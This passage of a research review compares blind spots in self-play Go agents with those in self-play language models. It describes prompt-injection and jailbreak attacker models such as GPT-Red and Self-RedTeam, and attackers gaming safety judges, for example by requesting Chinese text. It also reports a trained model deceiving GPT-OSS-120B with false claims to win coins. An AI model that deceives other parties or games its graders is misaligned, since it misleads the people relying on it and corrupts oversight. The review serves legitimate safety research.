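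To measure *b*, researchers would have to train agents with several amounts of compute and attack each one from scratch with the same method. They would need separate curves for ordinary self-play, added examples and repeated repair. They would also have to hold the agent's search constant, since the first fresh exploiter succeeded with little compute at 512 visits but hardly ever won at 4,096.

The existing results do not provide such a curve. At 4,096 visits, the original exploiter won 97% of its games using 10% as much training compute as its victim, while the ninth-round exploiter won 59% using 26% as much. One would expect this if repeated repair were increasing the compute needed for an attack. But each exploiter gives only an upper limit on the minimum compute needed, and the ninth-round exploiter's total includes about 420 GPU-days from round four that the team later thought it could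 have saved.

A real curve might also stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply. Suppose, for simplicity, that an exploiter tries kinds of loop at random until it finds one that the agent misjudges. If the agent misjudges half of them, the exploiter needs two tries on average. If repairs reduce that share to a quarter, it needs only four, but at 1% it needs 100. Developers could therefore make a lot of progress before attacks became much harder. To detect that progress, they could test each repaired network on a large set of varied loops that it had not trained on, and track the share it misjudges.

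## Language models trained by self-play

Language models trained by self-play show some of the same failures as game-playing agents, such as collapsing onto a few strategies and sharing errors that neither side corrects, but no published experiment seems to show that self-play caused a particular blind spot. Adversarial prompts also work against language models trained without self-play, so a successful attack on a self-play model is only weak evidence that self-play caused the weakness.

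For language models, "self-play" covers several methods. A model may attack and defend against harmful requests, play a game against a copy of itself, set itself exercises, or learn to improve on its own earlier answers. Some methods use two separate models that learn against each other. In every case, a move is a whole piece of text. A common learning rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and gives response *i* the advantage

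(*r*_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where *r*_i is its reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

### Attackers and defenders

The largest published example is GPT-Red, an OpenAI model that learns to attack other language models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used about as much computing power to train it as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working for someone, such as an email or a web page. One round of training works as follows:

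1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
2. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real attacker could not carry out. These earn nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task. Both models then update.

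The attacker is a separate model from the defenders and faces many of them. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, much as Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against exploiters.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained two language models in alternation, an attacker and a defender. The attacker writes jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to give help it should refuse. Another language model scores, from 0 to 1, how fully the defender's answer serves the harmful request. The attacker's reward is this score plus a separate one for the quality of its prompt, and the defender's reward is 1 minus the first score. The defender also answers harmless requests and is rewarded for being helpful, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

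*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request. A classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the model refused. The defender earns reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's main reward is the exact opposite of the defender's, and it earns a bonus for preserving the request's original intent.

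*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model for both roles. A judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (complete failure), and the program converts the score into opposite rewards for the two roles.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely, as judged by the reward model. Suppose one prompt produced an unsafe answer, which scores −1 for the defender. The attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would always score −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so its strategy was not a best response. The theorem does not show that training reaches this equilibrium.

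### Games against a copy

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game to improve its general reasoning. At each turn, a prompt tells the model which player it is, and the model writes out its reasoning and a move. When the game ends, the winner earns +1 and the loser −1, or both earn 0 for a draw. One model trained this way improved its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%.

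An earlier method, SPAG, used a single word game, Adversarial Taboo, in which one side tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes SPAG as an offline method with a discounted reward. An offline method learns from games collected beforehand, whereas SPIRAL generates new games with the current model throughout training.

### A proposer and a solver

In a third form of self-play, a proposer invents tasks and a solver attempts them. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses one model for both roles, with a special prompt for the proposer, and treats their interaction as a game in which they have opposing goals.

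Absolute Zero applies the idea to computer code. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied a loop of this kind:

1. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input.
2. A computer runs the program and records the output.
3. A filter decides whether the task may enter the training pool.
4. The solver predicts the output without running the program.
5. The solver earns a reward for a correct prediction, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate.

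The proposer receives the most reward for tasks that the solver always fails. This encourages difficult tasks but also defective ones, such as programs whose output changes each time they run. The solver can hardly ever predict that output, so the proposer receives nearly the full reward.

### Training against earlier outputs

SPIN starts from a set of prompts with expert answers. In each round, the model writes its own answers, and training then teaches it to favour the expert's answers over these. The next round uses answers from the updated model. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes the underlying problem as

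max over *r* of min over π of (E_expert[*r*] − E_π[*r*])

Here *r* is a scoring rule meant to separate the expert's answers from the model's, π is the model, and E is the average score. The gap is zero when the model's answers have the same distribution as the expert's.

SPIN does not search for prompts that the model handles badly. If the dataset lacks a type of request, more rounds of training will not add it. The resulting gap would look like poor coverage in self-play, but it would come from the expert data.

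### When one response plays both sides

Giving the same model opposite goals can stop it from learning. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo et al., 2026) proves this for a simple way of applying GRPO to two-player zero-sum games. In this method, the model writes one response containing a strategy for each player. The program scores that response once for the row player and once for the column player, then puts both scores into the same GRPO group.

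Suppose two responses score 0.6 and −0.2 as the row player. As the column player they score −0.6 and 0.2. The mean of all four scores is zero and their standard deviation is 0.447, which gives these advantages:

| Response | As row player | As column player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.34 | −1.34 | 0 |
| Second | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0 |

The two advantages in each pair apply to the same text, so whatever the scores are, the update that makes the text more likely exactly cancels the one that makes it less likely. If training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, only that penalty still influences the model.

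The proof does not cover methods where each role writes its own text. In SPIRAL, the winner's moves become more likely and the loser's less likely, so the updates need not cancel. But SPIRAL has a related problem when one role has an advantage. If the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, its average reward is +0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. With a shared baseline of 0, training tends to reinforce whatever the first player writes and discourage whatever the second player writes.

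SPIRAL therefore subtracts a separate running average for each role in each game. In this example, a win then counts as +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. Without separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

These failures appear quickly during training, whereas KataGo kept improving despite its blind spot. They are a risk of using one model for opposing roles, but they do not explain how a strong agent can remain exploitable.

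### Shared weights and missing attacks

In Go, a network that underrates an attack rarely plays it, so its copy never learns to defend against it. An attacker and defender that share weights could have the same problem. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that sharing weights mixes up the two objectives and makes attacks weaker and less varied. An attacker that has learned to be safe may refuse to write harmful prompts.

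A safety-trained Llama model refused to produce attacks, so the researchers used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker and kept the attacker's and defender's weights separate throughout. They also argue that any model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender.

Self-RedTeam shows that shared weights do not always prevent useful attacks. In one test, adversarial versions of harmful requests succeeded against the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 74.2% of the time. They succeeded 50.5% of the time after the model trained on a fixed set of attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. Both trained versions also learned from the same kind of ordinary conversations, so the comparison is reasonably direct.

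One reason may be that the two roles have different information. The attacker's input includes the original request and whether its intent is harmful, while the defender's includes only the disguised version. The same language model can therefore disguise a request that it would recognise as harmful in plain form, and then fail to recognise the disguised version as harmful. In Go, by contrast, both players see the same board and evaluate it with the same network.

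### Collapse onto a few attacks or tasks

An attacker rewarded only for success gains little by looking for a second method once the first one works. The Go exploiters likewise concentrated on one or two of KataGo's errors. A defender that trains against such an attacker may learn to stop that method and little else.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics to measure how varied they were. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose from 1.9 to 4.6.

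Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks tended to become less varied during GRPO training even when both the attacker and the defender were learning. Two recent techniques for preserving randomness did not fix this. In preliminary runs for GPT-Red, attackers facing a single defender also often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

Training against many defenders gave better results. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models with different weaknesses, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to adapt its method to the defender. This adaptation makes the training data more varied, but the data can still lack attacks that work on none of the nine defenders.

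Proposers can also collapse into generating a narrow range of questions. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies a "Diversity Illusion" as a major cause of failure in self-play for reasoning, and *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) warns that standard diversity measures can miss the collapse. The second paper suggests that games are less affected because their rules define the legal moves, while questions written in ordinary language have no comparable check.

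Rules alone don't prevent blind spots in self-play, since KataGo trained under the rules of Go and still neglected loops of stones. Language models have a further problem, because a model that proposes questions may be able to earn rewards with meaningless ones. A Go player can't do the equivalent because the rules fix what counts as a win.

### Cycling between attacker and defender

If an attacker and defender cycled, the attacker would return to old attacks as the defender forgot how to stop them. Wallace and colleagues checked for this in a smaller experiment by pairing attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender. Defenders also became steadily more robust to attacks outside the training set.

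During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to stop the attacker's current method, then recovered when the attacker found a new one. Comparisons between saved versions suggest progress, though the pattern alone could be a cycle. Attackers trained without a learning defender did well mainly against the model they had practised on, similar to the overfitting seen in laser tag.

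SPIRAL's main record of progress is less informative. Against a version saved 16 steps earlier, the model won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Either slow improvement or cycling could produce these figures.

Matches against an outside opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, revealed a weakness that the games between copies could not:

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation |
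|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% |
| After self-play on all three games | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary instruction-trained model | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% |

Self-play more than doubled the model's win rate at negotiation but left it well behind the ordinary model. The model may have learned a habit that works against a copy of itself but not against Gemini, or it may have learned too little. Kuhn poker is small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly, which would be a better test than any set of matches.

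### Errors that the grader rewards

In Go, the rules decide the winner, so the final result is always right even when both players misjudge the position. Many language tasks lack such a check, and the grader can share the model's errors or introduce its own.

#### Agreement instead of correctness

Pu and colleagues tested what happens when the solver is rewarded for consistency instead of correct answers. The model answers each question 16 times, and the reward for each answer is the fraction of the 16 that match it. If all 16 are the same wrong answer, each gets a reward of 1. If one is right and the other 15 are the same wrong answer, the right one gets 1/16 and the wrong ones get 15/16 each. Training then makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

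They ran the experiment with and without a filter that admits only programs that run successfully and give the same output twice. They also used a simple artificial language in which every program has one definite output. Accuracy after training was:

| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correctness | Off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
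| Agreement | Off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Accuracy before training was about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language. Without the filter, the agreement reward in Python approached its maximum within about 200 steps while nearly all the answers were wrong. The proposer did not correct this, because its reward was higher when the solver failed. Checking the proposer's tasks against real outputs even sped up the collapse, apparently because the solver more easily gave consistent answers to clear, simple tasks.

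The effect of rewarding correct predictions depended on the quality of the tasks. Without the filter, the reward did not help in Python, because the training pool filled with programs whose outputs were ambiguous. In the artificial language, where outputs could not be ambiguous, the same reward kept accuracy near its starting level.

When the filter let through 40% of the programs it should have rejected, accuracy on the trained task had already collapsed, but the average over several kinds of task was still close to its starting level. As with Elo ratings, the result depended on what went into the average. Unlike KataGo's failure, this collapse was obvious on ordinary examples of the task.

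#### Judges of harmful answers

Self-play exposes only one of the two kinds of error a safety judge can make, which is marking an acceptable answer as a failure. The attacker can earn rewards by producing such cases. In a task that banned special symbols, for example, OpenAI's attackers asked for an answer in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. Developers can notice such tricks because they appear repeatedly among the successful attacks.

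If the judge labels a harmful answer safe, the attacker gets no reward for it and the defender gets no penalty, so training gives neither model an incentive to expose the error. The equilibrium theorem has the same gap, since its guarantee covers only what the reward model classifies as unsafe.

Developers can reduce this risk by testing a model with a different judge from the one used in training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained a model with one safety classifier and tested it with another, and it still improved on most measures. The gains therefore probably didn't come only from the first classifier's quirks, but two classifiers may miss the same harmful answers.

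Bullwinkel and colleagues added a rule to block one way of getting around their judge. The defender gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are from a non-Latin alphabet. Like KataGo's ladder input, this rule is a hand-built fix for a known weakness.

### How language models differ from game agents

#### Knowledge from human text

AlphaZero learns Go from its own games, but a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing before self-play begins. It may have learned about many attacks and strategies that self-play would never discover, which should make some gaps in coverage less serious.

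A language model can recall the answer to a game with a familiar name without being able to work it out reliably. Nie and colleagues found that one model did very well on famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but much worse on unnamed tables of payoffs. Given four attempts, it found a strategy pair with low exploitability in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

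Nie and colleagues then trained the model on small games, rewarding it directly for low exploitability. Its success rate on unseen five-action games rose to 37% on average, although results varied widely between runs. A program calculated the best responses exactly, so this was not self-play. This method avoids the problem of an opponent that overlooks errors, but it only works in games small enough for the calculation.

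#### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

Many of these methods penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. This resembles regularised self-play, but the reference is usually a pretrained model instead of a uniform strategy. The penalty helps the model keep writing readable text and can limit sudden changes in strategy.

The penalty can also put some attacks out of reach. Paulus and colleagues have the attacker maximise its average reward minus β times its distance from the reference model. For a fixed defender, the best solution gives each attack *x* a probability proportional to

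ρ_ref(*x*) × *e*^(*R*(*x*)/β)

where ρ_ref(*x*) is the attack's probability under the reference model and *R*(*x*) is its reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can increase an attack's probability by a factor of at most *e*^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A nonsensical string that starts with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would still almost never appear, even if it always defeated the defender.

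Paulus and colleagues accept this limit and focus on attacks in natural language. They suggest that a separate filter could catch strings that look nothing like normal text. The defender's robustness in self-play is therefore not evidence of robustness to every possible input.

#### Rewards that are not opposite

A zero-sum game like Go can be a poor model of safety training. If an attacker earns a reward whenever the defender does badly, it can succeed by making the defender write gibberish. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker for getting harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused. The attacker then has to mislead the defender about whether a request is harmful.

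When both players can gain by cooperating, an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. With ordinary self-play, the models consistently became greedy. An agent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma is hard to exploit, but two such agents earn much less than two that cooperate.

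In a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split, agents trained to maximise both players' combined reward averaged 49.9 points each when they played one another, close to the maximum. Against greedy agents, they averaged 17.5 while their opponents averaged 50.6. Good results with similar partners had concealed this serious weakness, which arose because training had rewarded the agents for points their partners earned.

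#### Answers that a program can check

Checkable tasks make language-model self-play more like self-play in Go, because a program can run code or verify a mathematical answer without relying on the model's judgment. This prevents the solver from earning rewards by agreeing with itself. However, the proposer may not generate every kind of task the solver gets wrong, and checking can only correct errors on tasks that enter training.

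### Self-play or general vulnerability?

Language models were easy to attack before anyone trained them by self-play. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam with X-Teaming, an outside system that plans an attack over several turns of conversation and adapts it to the model's replies. Its success rates were:

| Model size | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 88% | 62% |
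| 7 billion parameters | 88% | 80% |
| 14 billion parameters | 76% | 66% |

Self-play lowered the attack success rate for all three models, so the remaining failures may be old weaknesses it left in place and are not evidence that it created new ones. Self-RedTeam trained on single requests, which could explain why attacks over several turns still worked so often.

GPT-5.6's results show how much measured robustness can depend on the test. In one exercise, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. On stronger attacks, datasets and a whole domain that Wallace and colleagues kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It resisted every attack in a human-written collection, after a correction for one grading error.

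GPT-Red could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 during the exercise, which makes this a harder test than replaying old attacks. But KataGo's loop training stopped the original exploiter only until the exploiter was trained further. A closer comparison to that case would use an attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6, rather than one that only adapts its drafts.

### Exploiters against frozen language models

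Researchers have often trained one language model to exploit another that stays fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-4.1, and Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a model against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raising the trained model's win rate from zero to 62.5%. These experiments show that fixed language models can be exploited, but they do not compare self-play with other training methods.

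Piche and colleagues seem to have run the closest test, using a game called Trust-and-Split. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes coins worth ten times as much to its holder. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to keep. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and give the coins to whoever values them more.

Piche and colleagues first froze GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that had not trained on this game, and trained a much smaller model to maximise its own reward against it. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted such claims and gave up coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced a similar result.

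The researchers then froze agents that had trained by self-play with Advantage Alignment, which changes the learning rule to account for how an agent's choices affect the other player's rewards. New agents trained against these opponents failed to exploit them and learned to cooperate instead, because the frozen agents punished greed and rewarded cooperation.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of self-play, because the frozen agents used a different base model from GPT-OSS-120B and had practised the game, while GPT-OSS-120B had not. Advantage Alignment also mattered, since without its extra term, self-play agents became greedy in every run, even when they practised against earlier versions of themselves.

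In one of the other games, removing those earlier versions reduced the average reward from 111 to 83, about what greedy agents earn. Removing them made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma or Trust-and-Split. Past opponents can therefore help an agent keep a good strategy, as in games, but they were not enough to produce one.

A more direct test could use two models from the Self-RedTeam experiments that started from the same model, one trained by self-play and the other on fixed attacks. Researchers could freeze both and train a new attacker against each with equal computing power. If the self-play model repeatedly showed a weakness that the other lacked across training runs, that would be good evidence that self-play had caused it.
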